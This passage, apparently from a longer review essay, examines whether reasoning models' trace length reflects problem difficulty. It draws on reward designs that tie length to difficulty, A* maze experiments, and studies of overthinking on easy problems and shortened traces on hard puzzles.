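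The bias might still contribute to the ranking if it were stronger for hard problems. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that it is, because a model makes more wrong attempts on a hard training set, and these implicitly push it towards longer responses until it can solve most of the questions. If the model can also recognise the kinds of problem on which it usually fails, it could learn to write more about those. Length would then track empirical difficulty even if the extra tokens did not improve its answers.

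This is plausible for PPO, where every failure can earn a negative reward. I think the argument is weaker for GRPO, because the advantages in a group always sum to zero. If 4 of 16 answers are right, the advantages of the right answers sum to about 6.9 and those of the wrong answers to about −6.9. A harder question produces more wrong answers, but each one has a smaller negative advantage.

### Training that ties length to difficulty

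Other training methods deliberately include length in the reward. The simplest is a length penalty, which gives a long right answer a smaller reward than a short one. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes many variations. One of them, AutoThink, reduces the reward for right answers as they get longer but increases it for longer wrong answers. *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes another, ConciseR, which starts to optimise length only when every attempt at a problem is right. The pressure to be brief therefore applies only to problems the model finds easy.

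Even a plain length penalty can strengthen the link between length and difficulty. When Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with one, its responses to GSM8K were 53% shorter than under GRPO, with no loss of accuracy. Its responses to AIME 2024 were only 9% shorter, and accuracy fell from 29.6% to 25.4%. This is probably because short attempts still solve easy problems and receive the full reward, but more often fail on hard ones and receive none.

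Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAST*, set a target length for each problem. They took models distilled from R1, sampled 20 responses to each problem in a training set, and calculated a budget:

budget = p × (average length of the right answers) + (1 − p) × (maximum length)

Here p is the share of responses that were correct, and the maximum length was 4,096 tokens. If 15 of the 20 responses are correct and those 15 average 800 tokens, the budget is 1,624 tokens. If only 5 are correct and they average 1,600 tokens, the budget is 3,472. If none are correct, it is the full 4,096.

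A right answer scores 0.5 if it uses exactly its budget, 0.75 if it uses half, and as little as 0.1 if it goes far over. A wrong answer scores −0.55 if it uses half its budget and −0.1 once it reaches the budget. Shen and colleagues then built about 10,000 pairs of responses and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring one in each. In practice, this meant preferring the shorter of two right answers and the longer of two wrong ones.

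This training shortened the 32-billion-parameter model's responses to the easiest level of MATH problems by 58.5% and to the hardest level by 40.8%. Accuracy across all levels rose from 94.4% to 95.8%. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, training on only the pairs of right answers shortened responses by 59.8% and lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.0%, while training on only the pairs of wrong answers lengthened responses by 17.8% and raised accuracy to 94.6%.

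Shen and colleagues calculated their budgets once, before training, according to *Incentivizing Dual Process Thinking for Efficient Large Language Model Reasoning* (2025), which uses the same formula. Wu and colleagues' method, CODA, instead re-estimates difficulty as the model improves, using the share of the model's 16 current attempts that are correct. When that share is above 75%, longer correct answers receive a smaller reward than shorter ones, and when it is below 25%, they receive a larger one. Between those thresholds, length doesn't affect the reward.

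If 15 of 16 attempts are right, a right answer one standard deviation longer than the group's average earns about 0.89, and one that is one standard deviation shorter earns about 0.96. If only 2 of 16 are right, the longer answer earns about 1.07 and the shorter one about 1.03. Wrong answers always earn zero. When Wu and colleagues also gave the bonus to wrong answers, responses grew substantially but accuracy did not improve.

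These small differences in reward had a large effect. Compared with GRPO, CODA cut the average response to GSM8K from 825 tokens to 311, while the average response to AIME 2024 barely changed, from 8,077 to 8,023. AIME responses were about 10 times as long as GSM8K responses under GRPO and about 26 times as long under CODA. The problems were the same, and accuracy on each benchmark did not change, so the steeper relationship between length and difficulty came from the reward.

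Before R1's reinforcement learning, DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on example traces, including deliberately concise ones that it had prompted DeepSeek-V3 to write for sums such as 1 + 1. In a later round of fine-tuning, the examples for simple queries such as "hello" had no trace. R1 therefore learned partly from examples to use fewer tokens on simple tasks, a tendency that Guo and colleagues present as the model allocating computation according to complexity.

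Other models whose traces get longer as problems get harder may also have been trained to do this, but most companies don't publish enough about their training for outsiders to check. Trace length can still be informative in such models. CODA measures difficulty by the model's own failure rate, so a long trace from a model trained this way is some evidence that the model often failed on similar problems in training. It is much weaker evidence that the problem requires many operations, because the reward doesn't measure the number of operations required.

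## Trace length against an exact count of operations: the maze experiments

Nobody knows how many operations it takes to solve most of the problems people give to reasoning models, and outsiders can't tell how closely a problem resembles a company's training data. Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University avoided both difficulties in its maze experiments by training small models from scratch and comparing their traces with those of A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths.

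### How A* search becomes a trace

A* explores a grid one cell at a time. It keeps a list, called the frontier, of cells it has found but not yet examined. Each cell has a count of the steps taken to reach it from the start and an estimate of the steps left. In these experiments, the estimate is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. A* examines the frontier cell with the lowest sum of the two, adds any free neighbours it has not yet reached to the frontier, and repeats until it examines the goal. Because the estimate is never too high, the resulting path is as short as possible.

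"Beyond A*" (Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) records the steps of A* search as text. The program writes "create" when A* adds a cell to the frontier and "close" when it examines one. The smallest example is a 3 × 3 grid with the start at (0, 2), the goal at (1, 0) and a wall at (1, 2).

| Tokens | What A* does |
|---|---|
| create 0 2 c0 c3 | Adds the start: 0 steps taken, at least 3 left |
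| close 0 2 c0 c3 | Examines the start |
| create 0 1 c1 c2 | Adds its only free neighbour |
| close 0 1 c1 c2 | Examines that cell |
| create 0 0 c2 c1 | Adds one of its neighbours, with a sum of 3 |
| create 1 1 c2 c1 | Adds another, also with a sum of 3 |
| close 0 0 c2 c1 | Breaks the tie in favour of (0, 0) |
| create 1 0 c3 c0 | Adds the goal |
| close 1 0 c3 c0 | Examines the goal and stops |

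Each operation takes five tokens: its name, two coordinates and two costs. The nine operations take 45 tokens, and the path comes after them. Every operation takes the same number of tokens, so the length of a correct trace is exactly proportional to the number of operations A* performs.

Transformers can learn to write such traces very accurately. When A* broke ties by a fixed rule, so that each maze had only one correct trace, Lehnert and colleagues' models reproduced it exactly on more than 90% of test mazes. Many of these traces were thousands of tokens long.

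### Half a million mazes

*Performative Thinking?* uses a purpose-built model because the procedure behind the model's traces is fully defined and checkable, and because the experimenters can control exactly how complex each problem is. *Beyond Semantics*, a longer paper from the same group (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), adds that such checks are nearly impossible with a model like R1. R1's traces run to dozens of pages of ambiguous prose, and outsiders have no access to its training data.

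The group generated 500,000 mazes on 30 × 30 grids using Wilson's algorithm, which builds a maze from random walks and erases any loops they make. They chose a random start and goal in each maze and recorded the A* trace and the shortest path. Their model had the architecture of Qwen2.5 0.5B, a small open model, but a vocabulary of only 944 tokens, which reduced it to about 380 million parameters. They started these at random values, so the model learned only from the mazes, and trained it for 255,000 steps of eight mazes each, or about four passes through the data. The trained model found a valid path in 80% of 1,000 new Wilson mazes.

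The group then tested the model on 100 grids with no obstacles between start and goal. Walls filled the outer four rows and columns on each side, leaving an open area of 22 × 22 cells. In one example, the goal was four moves away, and A* needed 25 operations, or 125 tokens. The model solved 5 of the 100 grids. On some of the easiest, it kept generating text until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens without producing a valid path.

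The group also used four other maze generators. Kruskal's algorithm and randomized depth-first search produce mazes without loops, as Wilson's does, but Kruskal's tends to produce short dead ends and depth-first search long corridors. Drunkard's Walk digs out cells along a random walk, which leaves open caves and looping passages. The fourth generator, which randomly turns between 30% and 50% of cells into walls and can leave loops, comes from Lehnert and colleagues, who called their final model Searchformer. Valmeekam and colleagues trained a second model on 500,000 Searchformer-style mazes.

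| Test mazes (1,000 of each) | Loops possible | Solved by Wilson-trained model | Solved by Searchformer-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | No | 79.9% | 40.8% |
| Kruskal | No | 83.2% | 44.6% |
| Depth-first search | No | 54.0% | 19.9% |
| Drunkard's Walk | Yes | 0.0% | 62.1% |
| Searchformer-style | Yes | 0.0% | 56.2% |

*Performative Thinking?* compares the lengths of the model's and A*'s traces in scatter plots but gives no correlation coefficients. It finds a visible relationship on Wilson mazes, none on Searchformer-style mazes, and a very loose one across all five maze types. Part of its argument is that few points lie near the line where the two lengths are equal. This is a stricter test than correlation, because a model whose traces were always twice as long as A*'s would have a perfect correlation but no points on the line.

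### What the correlations cover

Valmeekam and colleagues report the coefficients:

| Model | Test mazes | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson-trained | All five types | 0.008 | 0.413 |
| Wilson-trained | Wilson only | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| Wilson-trained | Searchformer-style only | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Searchformer-trained | All five types | 0.197 | 0.509 |

On Wilson mazes, the model's traces had almost exactly the same order by length as A*'s, yet Pearson's correlation was only 0.40. A few runaway traces could explain the gap. Suppose, as an invented example, that A*'s traces average 2,500 tokens, with a standard deviation of 1,300. The model's trace matches A*'s in length on 99 mazes in every 100, but on the other one, chosen at random, it runs to 32,000 tokens. Pearson's correlation would then be about 0.40, while Spearman's would be about 0.98 because it uses only ranks. One runaway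 trace in a hundred could therefore be enough to produce the reported pair of correlations.

The same effect probably explains some of the gap in the results for all five types, where the model often reached the token limit. Those results are also harder to interpret because they mix mazes that the Wilson-trained model usually solves with two types it never solves, so the overall correlation of 0.413 doesn't describe how the model behaves on any one type.

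So for mazes like those in training, trace length predicts very well which mazes take A* more operations. Valmeekam and colleagues think this may be an artefact of the training distribution. The model learned from traces whose length was proportional to the number of operations A* performed, so it could produce traces of similar length by imitation, without adapting its computation to the problem.

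### Distance from the training data

*Performative Thinking?* concludes that trace length reflects distance from the training data, which combines two claims. The first is that length follows A*'s operation count only on familiar kinds of maze. The coefficients support this, at least for the two maze types that Valmeekam and colleagues report separately. The second is that length itself measures unfamiliarity. If so, traces should get longer as mazes get less familiar. The runaway traces on open grids fit that prediction, but neither paper plots trace length against any measure of distance.

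Neither paper independently measures how far a maze is from the training data. Both use the name of the maze generator as a proxy, and *Performative Thinking?* identifies the distant types partly by the absence of a correlation between trace length and operation count, which makes its argument somewhat circular. An independent measure could be the probability the model assigns to a maze's description, or the number of loops in the maze.

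Loops could be a large part of the explanation. Wilson mazes have none, so there is only one route to each cell, and the model trained on them never saw A* reach a cell by a second route and have to skip it. On an open grid, this happens constantly. The Wilson-trained model solved between 54% and 83% of the mazes of each type without loops, and none from the two generators that allow them. The model trained on mazes with loops solved some of every type, and solved Drunkard's Walk mazes more often than the type it was trained on. Not having learned to skip such cells is a very specific kind of unfamiliarity, and it might make the Wilson-trained model fail even on a maze that otherwise looked familiar.

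In another experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues kept the maze generator the same and varied the amount of work A* had to do. They trained a model on 50,000 Wilson mazes whose A* traces had between 1,000 and 3,500 tokens, then tested it on mazes with traces inside and outside that range.

| Length of the A* trace | Mazes solved |
|---|---|
| Under 1,000 tokens | 72.8% |
| 1,000–3,500 (as in training) | 67.8% |
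| 3,500–4,000 | 35.0% |
| 4,000–4,500 | 16.2% |

Mazes with unusually short A* traces were also outside the training range, but the model solved them slightly more often than mazes within it. Accuracy fell only when A* needed more operations than in training. Here the amount of work predicted failure better than distance from the training data alone. But work and distance aren't fully separate, because only longer traces require the model to continue past any point it reached in training. Valmeekam and colleagues don't report how long the model's own traces were in this test.

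An earlier study of a much larger model gives better evidence for the distance explanation. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested OpenAI's o1-preview on common and rare versions of five tasks. They defined familiarity by how often each version occurs in internet text, independently of the model's behaviour. In one task, the model decoded messages in which every letter had moved 13 places along the alphabet, a common cipher, or 12 places, a rare one. The procedure is the same for both, but o1-preview used far more tokens on the rare cipher. It also used far more when forming acronyms from the second letters of words than from the first. Its accuracies on these were 99.9% and 100%, so failed attempts can't explain the extra length.

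However, o1-preview used almost the same number of tokens for both versions of the other three tasks (Pig Latin, sorting and applying a linear function). Unfamiliarity can therefore lengthen a trace even when the algorithm is no more complex, but it doesn't always.

### Failed and capped traces

The coefficient of 0.02 on Searchformer-style mazes comes entirely from failures, since the Wilson-trained model solved none of them. It shows that trace length is almost uncorrelated with A*'s operation count when the model fails completely, but not whether the correlation would also disappear on unfamiliar mazes that the model could solve.

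Many of these traces may not be searches. Valmeekam and colleagues wrote a program that checks each operation against the rules of A*. Across the five types of maze, it found text that did not form a proper operation in 36% of the Wilson-trained model's traces. The number of tokens in such a trace doesn't measure the number of search steps, even if incorrect steps are counted.

A more informative analysis would leave out failed and capped traces and give separate coefficients for Kruskal and depth-first mazes, which the Wilson-trained model often solves although it never trained on them. Neither paper includes such an analysis. Valmeekam and colleagues also don't give a coefficient for the Searchformer-trained model on Searchformer-style mazes alone. If the distance explanation is right, that correlation should be high, and the same model's correlation on Wilson mazes should be lower.

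Failing to solve mazes does not by itself break the correlation between trace length and operation count. The Wilson-trained model failed on a fifth of Wilson mazes, but the rank correlation across all of these mazes, solved or not, was 0.98. The failures on unfamiliar mazes seem different in that the model no longer produces anything close to an A* trace.

The failures also matter in practice because someone who doesn't know the answer usually can't tell whether a long trace comes from a long but successful search or from a model that has gone badly wrong.

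### Whether A*'s count is the right one

The count of operations is exact, but only for one algorithm with one way of estimating distance and breaking ties. This matters most on open grids, where every cell in the rectangle between start and goal lies on some shortest path, so all of them tie. In the four-move example, A* examined all eight cells in the rectangle, although the path contains only five. If it always broke ties this way, a start and goal in opposite corners of the open area would make it examine all 484 cells and write about 4,800 tokens, more than in any A* trace in the test of Wilson mazes with long traces. Some of these "trivial" grids may therefore require a lot of computation for A*, although Kambhampati and colleagues describe them as requiring very little and a person can see the route at a glance.

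A network also doesn't have to solve a maze the way A* does. Lehnert and colleagues trained a model on A* traces for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and sampled 32 solutions to each training puzzle. They kept the one with the shortest trace if the solution was optimal and the trace was shorter than the original, then trained the model on the results. After three rounds, traces that led to optimal solutions were on average 26.8% shorter than A*'s. Lehnert and colleagues describe this as a more efficient search, while Kambhampati and colleagues object to reading shorter traces that way. Under either interpretation, the model's trace can list fewer operations than A* performs.

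Valmeekam and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They trained a model on mazes paired at random with the search traces of other mazes. It solved 83.3% of Wilson mazes, slightly more than the model trained on correct traces, although none of its own traces were valid. Its training data contained no link between the length of a trace and the maze it was paired with. A model trained on solutions alone solved only 10%, so the irrelevant traces still helped, perhaps partly by giving the model extra passes through its layers, as filler tokens can.

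They also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a much larger model that had already been trained on ordinary text. After fine-tuning on solutions alone, without traces, it solved 99.7% of Wilson mazes, though they note that it may have seen maze problems before. For that model, the number of operations A* needs is a very poor predictor of how many tokens the model has to write.

Other measures of computational effort may suit neural networks better. *Critical Thinking* (Lee, Rush and Vafa, 2025) used ten tasks that require following a changing state, such as tracking objects through a series of swaps, and found the response length at which each model was most accurate. Across 11 models, including R1 and o3-mini, this length had an average correlation of 0.80 with the number of sequential steps in the task, but only 0.23 with the number of possible states. In the earlier example of a ball under cups, adding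 swaps would call for a longer trace, but adding cups would make little difference. The study measured the most accurate length rather than the typical one, and used problems the models could mostly solve. Its results still suggest that some kinds of algorithmic complexity affect length much more than others, so a weak correlation with one operation count doesn't rule out a strong one with another.

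### From small imitators to large reasoning models

The maze models learned to write traces by imitating a single algorithm, whereas large reasoning models are trained on a vast range of text, and reinforcement learning can lengthen or shorten their traces depending on what succeeds. Valmeekam and colleagues did apply reinforcement learning to the Wilson-trained model, using GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. The model's accuracy on Wilson mazes rose from 79.9% to 89.6%, but it still solved none of the Drunkard's Walk or Searchformer-style mazes. They don't report whether the training changed how closely its trace length tracked A*'s operation count.

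The paper's experiment with Qwen3-8B suggests that the total failure on unfamiliar mazes may be partly a result of training a small model from scratch. After fine-tuning on 50,000 Wilson mazes with A* traces written in English, Qwen3-8B solved 53.4% of Drunkard's Walk mazes, where the small model had solved none, but only 6% of Searchformer-style mazes. Trace lengths for the Drunkard's Walk mazes would allow a better test of the distance explanation, because the model solved many of them despite their being unfamiliar, but the paper doesn't give those lengths.

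For large reasoning models, the closest equivalent to A*'s count of operations comes from logic puzzles. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) found that o1 generated more hidden tokens on puzzles where a conventional solver had to backtrack more often. On the hardest puzzles, however, o1 sometimes generated fewer tokens per backtrack than the ratio that was most successful.

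## Trace length on easy and hard problems in large reasoning models

Researchers studying large reasoning models rarely have a measure like A*'s operation count to compare with trace length, so they rank problems by school grade, puzzle size, how often models fail, or how long people take to solve them. Depending on the ranking and the model, they have found long traces for trivial problems, short traces for very hard ones, or a fairly steady rise in length with difficulty.

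### Long traces for trivial problems

The best-known example of a wasteful trace comes from Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024). In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, they asked QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, what 2 plus 3 is. Its first solution took 39 tokens, but the full response ran to 901 tokens and gave the answer 13 times. The model checked the sum by subtraction, in binary and in Roman numerals, and discussed whether modular arithmetic might change the result. On average, the early reasoning models in the study used about 20 times as many tokens on this question as conventional models did.

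Chen and colleagues then split the responses to three sets of mathematics problems into "solutions", stretches of text that each contain an answer. When a response contained the right answer anywhere, the first solution had it in more than 92% of cases, and that first solution usually took up less than 60% of the tokens. In the remaining cases a later solution was the first to be right, but overall the later solutions added little accuracy for their length.

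People often cite this study as evidence that reasoning models write too much about easy problems. They do, but total length in the same study still rose with difficulty:

| Problems | R1's accuracy | R1's tokens | Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy | Llama's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDIV (elementary school) | 97.1% | 845 | 95.6% | 166 |
| GSM8K (grade school) | 96.4% | 1,056 | 92.6% | 220 |
| MATH500 (school competitions) | 96.4% | 2,704 | 75.4% | 553 |

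Llama 3.3 70B, from Meta, is a conventional model that writes no separate trace. R1 wrote about five times as much as Llama on every set, so its long answers to easy problems seem to reflect a general wordiness. The ratio of response length on hard problems to that on easy ones was about the same for both models. R1's accuracy hardly differed between the three sets, so its failure rate can't explain why it wrote three times as much on competition problems as on elementary ones.

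Chen and colleagues found that on MATH500, R1 averaged 4.6 solutions per response on the two easiest levels and 3.9 on the two hardest, although the number of tokens rose with the level. Each solution was therefore longer on harder problems, and the model repeated itself less. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) examined the same two reasoning models and found that they switched between approaches more often on harder problems and in responses that turned out to be wrong. It argues that the models abandon promising approaches too early. If so, some of the extra length on hard problems comes from abandoned attempts.

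### Short traces for hard puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* reported the opposite problem, in which traces became shorter as puzzles became very hard. The Apple team used four puzzles that it could make larger without changing the rules, and checked every move with a simulator. The puzzles were Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing, Checker Jumping and Blocks World. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row must swap sides by sliding or jumping forward. In Blocks World, the solver restacks lettered blocks into a given order.

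| Puzzle | What grows | Moves in the shortest solution | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Disks (n) | 2ⁿ − 1 | 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Checkers of each colour (n) | (n + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Pairs of people | Grows roughly in line with the number of pairs | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | Blocks | Grows roughly in line with the number of blocks | 30 blocks, for R1 |

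The number of moves is a poor measure of the relative difficulty of different puzzles. The Apple team suggests that models may have seen few large River Crossing examples in training, and says it uses complexity mainly to compare different sizes of the same puzzle.

The team compared R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with conventional versions that don't write long traces, giving both models in each pair the same total number of tokens. The conventional version could therefore make several short attempts for each long attempt by the reasoning version. It did at least as well as the reasoning version on small puzzles. The reasoning version did better on medium puzzles, and both scored zero on large ones.

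The reasoning models at first used more thinking tokens roughly in proportion to problem complexity, then used fewer as accuracy approached zero. The drop was steepest in OpenAI's o3-mini and mildest in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most traces ended well below the limit, which was 64,000 tokens for R1 and Claude, so the team concluded that the models fail to use the computation available to them on harder problems.

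### Replies and replications

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the collapse came mainly from the design of the experiments. (Anthropic's Claude Opus did most of the writing.) A Hanoi solution takes about ten tokens per move, so a complete list needs about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13. The 13-disk list exceeds the token limit. Lawsen also objected to the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles. The revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking* leaves out Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs.

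Neither correction removes the collapse, which began at smaller sizes. A complete list for 8 disks takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen accepts that models fail well before the limit, and suggests that they stop early because they wrongly estimate how much they can write. In one output posted on Twitter, a model broke off a Hanoi solution "to avoid making this too long". But a model that only stopped early would leave a correct, unfinished list, and the Apple team found errors. With 8 disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 out of 255. Giving the models the algorithm in the prompt didn't help.

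Abbreviation could still explain part of the fall in thinking tokens. The Apple team prompted models to write out the complete list of moves whenever they explored a solution in their trace. Lawsen notes that on large puzzles, models tend to skip this and go straight to the final list. Some of the writing may therefore have moved from the trace to the answer, and the team's measure of effort counted only thinking tokens. This wouldn't explain a fall on River Crossing, where even a complete list is short.

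Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They did so with very high accuracy in fewer than 5,000 tokens, whereas listing all 32,767 moves would take about 330,000. Lawsen ran only a few trials, and the models could have recalled such a well-known program. Still, the number of tokens a puzzle requires can vary more than sixtyfold with the form of answer the prompt asks for.

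*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* tried to remove the output limit as a factor by asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Hanoi moves at a time. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, and total tokens fell from that point. Part of this fall occurred because an early mistake ends the trial, leaving fewer requests to count. But the paper reports that the average number of tokens per request, which avoids this problem, also dropped on puzzles the model could not solve. Failure on the same puzzle can come with high token use too. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at only four disks but kept using many tokens, often moving disks back and forth without progress.

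The River Crossing results changed more. With only solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's token use followed its failure rate rather than the size of the puzzle. It used the most tokens and failed most often with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat. With a four-seat boat, it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs, which take nearly 200 crossings, without using many more tokens. A simple routine works in that case: two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across.

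More recent models don't all show a fall in length. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, on puzzles that ranged from trivial to hard for people. Average length rose from 4,000–11,000 tokens at the easiest level to 20,000–61,000 at the hardest, while GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 5.7% and the other three models' accuracy fell below 1%. If a training quirk caused Apple's results, as Sébastien Bubeck claims, GPT-5 doesn't seem to have it on these puzzles. However, each average covers a whole difficulty level, so it could hide a fall on the very hardest puzzles.

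Later evidence supports the sudden drop in accuracy better than the fall in length. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that success drops sharply past a certain problem size on most of its tasks. The models' intermediate steps become unreliable, and some outputs are invalid or incomplete despite a large token budget, but the paper warns that the drop doesn't mean the models "stop reasoning".

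### How a token cap distorts the figures

Suppose a model would write 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens in three attempts at an easy problem, and 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 in three attempts at a hard one. The averages are 2,000 and 20,000. If the experimenters cap each attempt at 8,000 tokens, the hard problem's average falls to 8,000, and the tenfold difference shrinks to fourfold. An even harder problem would also average 8,000, so length no longer distinguishes between problems on which nearly every attempt reaches the cap.

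A cap on trace length can also lower measured accuracy, because an attempt that hits the cap usually has no final answer and counts as wrong. If a study measures difficulty by failure rate, these cutoffs make problems with long traces look harder, which creates some correlation between length and difficulty even if there would be none without the cap.

A cap on trace length can't reverse the trend by itself, because a longer attempt never gets a lower token count than a shorter one. A cap can reverse it if researchers also discard unfinished responses, because only the attempts that happened to be short remain. The Apple team excluded responses that didn't follow the requested format, but this probably had little effect on its results because most traces ended well below the limit.

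The token cap matters more in Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, which tested two models with 1.5 billion parameters: a distilled version of R1, and DeepScaleR, which has had further reinforcement learning. Each model attempted every question ten times, with a cap of about 8,000 tokens, and Su and colleagues measured difficulty by how many of the ten attempts were right. On MATH, right answers averaged between 2,400 and 3,000 tokens and wrong ones between 6,100 and 6,600. Many of the wrong attempts probably reached the cap, since their average length was so close to it.

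One of their comparisons largely avoids this problem. Some questions were easy for both models, meaning that each got all ten attempts right, while others were easy for only one. The second group is presumably a little harder. On MATH, DeepScaleR averaged 1,691 tokens on the questions that both models found easy and 2,833 on those that only it found easy. The distilled R1 model showed a similar but smaller increase, from 2,323 to 3,126. Failed attempts can't explain the difference, because there weren't any. (On GSM8K, the distilled R1 model showed no significant difference.)

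There was no such consistency on the questions that a model never got right. The table gives average lengths for MATH:

| MATH questions | DeepScaleR's tokens | Distilled R1's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Only DeepScaleR never solved | 5,240 | 5,412 |
| Neither model ever solved | 5,846 | 6,500 |
| Only the distilled R1 model never solved | 6,646 | 7,387 |

Responses to the questions that neither model solved were of intermediate length, though they should have been the longest if length tracked difficulty. Su and colleagues suggest that the models may underestimate the hardest questions or lack the knowledge to attempt them properly. In three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, responses were longest on questions that the model sometimes solved, and shorter on those it never solved. Some attempts at these hardest questions must have been short, since the average would not have been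 lower if they had all reached the length cap. But the attempts that did reach the cap might have run much longer without it, so the uncapped average could still be highest on the hardest questions.

### A problem and its parts

If length measured the work a problem takes, two unrelated problems in one prompt should need about as many tokens as the two need separately. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, use this as a test. They define complexity as the smallest number of basic steps in which a fixed Turing machine can solve a problem, and propose that an ideal model's average trace length, C, should be proportional to it. For unrelated problems A and B, it follows that

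C(A and B) ≈ C(A) + C(B)

The test is convenient because it requires no knowledge of how complex either problem is.

Their opening example is a failure. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 1,197 tokens on a question about squaring, but only 817 on a question that combined a sum with the squaring. It was also right less often on the squaring question alone, 38% of the time compared with 50%. (Three and four right answers out of eight would give those percentages, so the gap in accuracy may be chance.)

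Zhang and colleagues then paired problems from different subjects in MATH500 and gave 11 models the problems in each pair separately and together. If two problems take 1,000 and 2,000 tokens separately and 2,000 together, the combined length differs from the sum by 1,000 tokens, or 33%. Across 250 pairs, the average difference was between 32% and 53% of the average sum, depending on the model, and larger models did no better than small ones. Some of this difference is noise, because eight attempts at a problem give only a rough estimate of its average trace length.

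In a different test, trace length rose consistently with the number of times a model had to repeat an operation, for almost all of the same models. Zhang and colleagues wrote 40 questions that involve repeating an operation, such as updating a matrix, and made 30 versions of each, with 1 to 30 repetitions. They averaged trace length over the 40 questions for each number of repetitions. For ten of the models, the Spearman correlation between repetitions and average length was 0.967 or higher. It was 0.875 for the smallest distilled R1 model, whose traces on the language questions tended to get shorter as repetitions increased (correlation of −0.346).

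These results are compatible because they involve different comparisons. The repetition test compares versions of the same question, and averaging removes most of the variation between attempts. A model could pass it by writing a paragraph for every repetition, without using a consistent number of tokens for a given amount of work. The same model can still write more about squaring a number than about a longer question that includes a squaring step.

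Zhang and colleagues also retrained four small models so that the length of their reasoning on two problems together would be closer to the sum of the lengths on each problem alone. A larger model answered each pair of problems separately and together, eight times each. For each pair, the researchers picked the correct answers whose separate lengths came closest to adding up to the combined length, and trained the small models on them. For the smallest model, the average gap between the combined length and the sum fell from 53% to 31%, and the correlation between repetitions and length rose from 0.875 to 0.977. Its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 47.6% to 52.4%, compared with 49.3% after training on randomly chosen correct answers from the same larger model.

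They take this as evidence that better models follow the rule more closely. But choosing traces with matching lengths might also remove rambling or unusually hurried ones, which could improve accuracy by itself. About 3,900 examples were enough to change how a small model's trace length varies with the problem, so training may largely determine that pattern in other models too, as it does when rewards favour longer answers to harder problems.

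### Studies in which length rises with difficulty

Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, measured difficulty by input size. Like Amiri and colleagues, they proved that some tasks need a number of reasoning tokens at least proportional to input size, but their proof assumes an idealised transformer that can combine only a limited amount of information to produce each token. On three such tasks, including deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s, GPT-5.2's token use grew roughly in line with input size. Gemini 2.5 Pro used more tokens, and accuracy dropped substantially when the reasoning budget was too small.

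Their theory also covers pointer chasing, a task in which each entry in a list gives the position of the next one to look up. The number of tokens needed grows with the number of jumps, not with the length of the list, so a model could answer a question about a very long list in a short trace.

In *OckBench*, Du, Kang and colleagues (2025) measured difficulty by how often models fail. Their benchmark has 200 problems in mathematics, coding and science. Across nine OpenAI models and effort settings, problems with lower pass rates generally got longer responses. Responses to problems that the models almost never solved varied widely in length and were often very long, with no sign of a general fall like the one in Apple's puzzles.

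Gemini 3 Pro used about 20,000 tokens on nearly every problem, easy or hard. Gemini 3 Flash jumped to about 64,000 tokens on roughly the last quarter of the problems, probably because it reached its output limit. That result seems to come from a different setting than the benchmark's main table, where Gemini 3 Flash averages only 1,615 tokens over all 200 problems.

The way Du and colleagues chose the problems limits how far these results apply. They removed problems that models nearly always or nearly never solved, so the benchmark contains few trivial problems like 2 + 3. From the rest, they kept those on which models differed most in trace length.

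A third measure of difficulty is how long people take to answer a question. In *m2sv*, Shin, Buriek and Molybog (2026) showed models a street photograph and a map of the same intersection and asked which way the camera was facing. They divided 200 of these questions into easy, medium and hard thirds by people's median response time. Gemini 3 Pro's traces got longer from easy to medium to hard, while its accuracy fell from 82% to 65% to 50%.

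Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, wrote long responses whose length showed no consistent trend with difficulty. Shin and colleagues then fine-tuned it on correct traces from Gemini 2.5 Pro and trained it further with reinforcement learning. Its accuracy rose from 34.3% to 43.9%, even though its traces became short and almost the same length for easy and hard questions. The Gemini trace they print as an example describes the photograph, goes through the options one by one and draws a conclusion. If most of the training traces follow that pattern, the model may have learned a fixed format that takes about the same number of tokens however hard the photograph is to place.

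It isn't clear whether the Gemini 3 Pro figures measure its full reasoning traces, since Google doesn't publish them. Shin and colleagues left out GPT-5 because it often gave only an answer, which suggests they counted the explanation a model shows to users.

### Models that choose their own length

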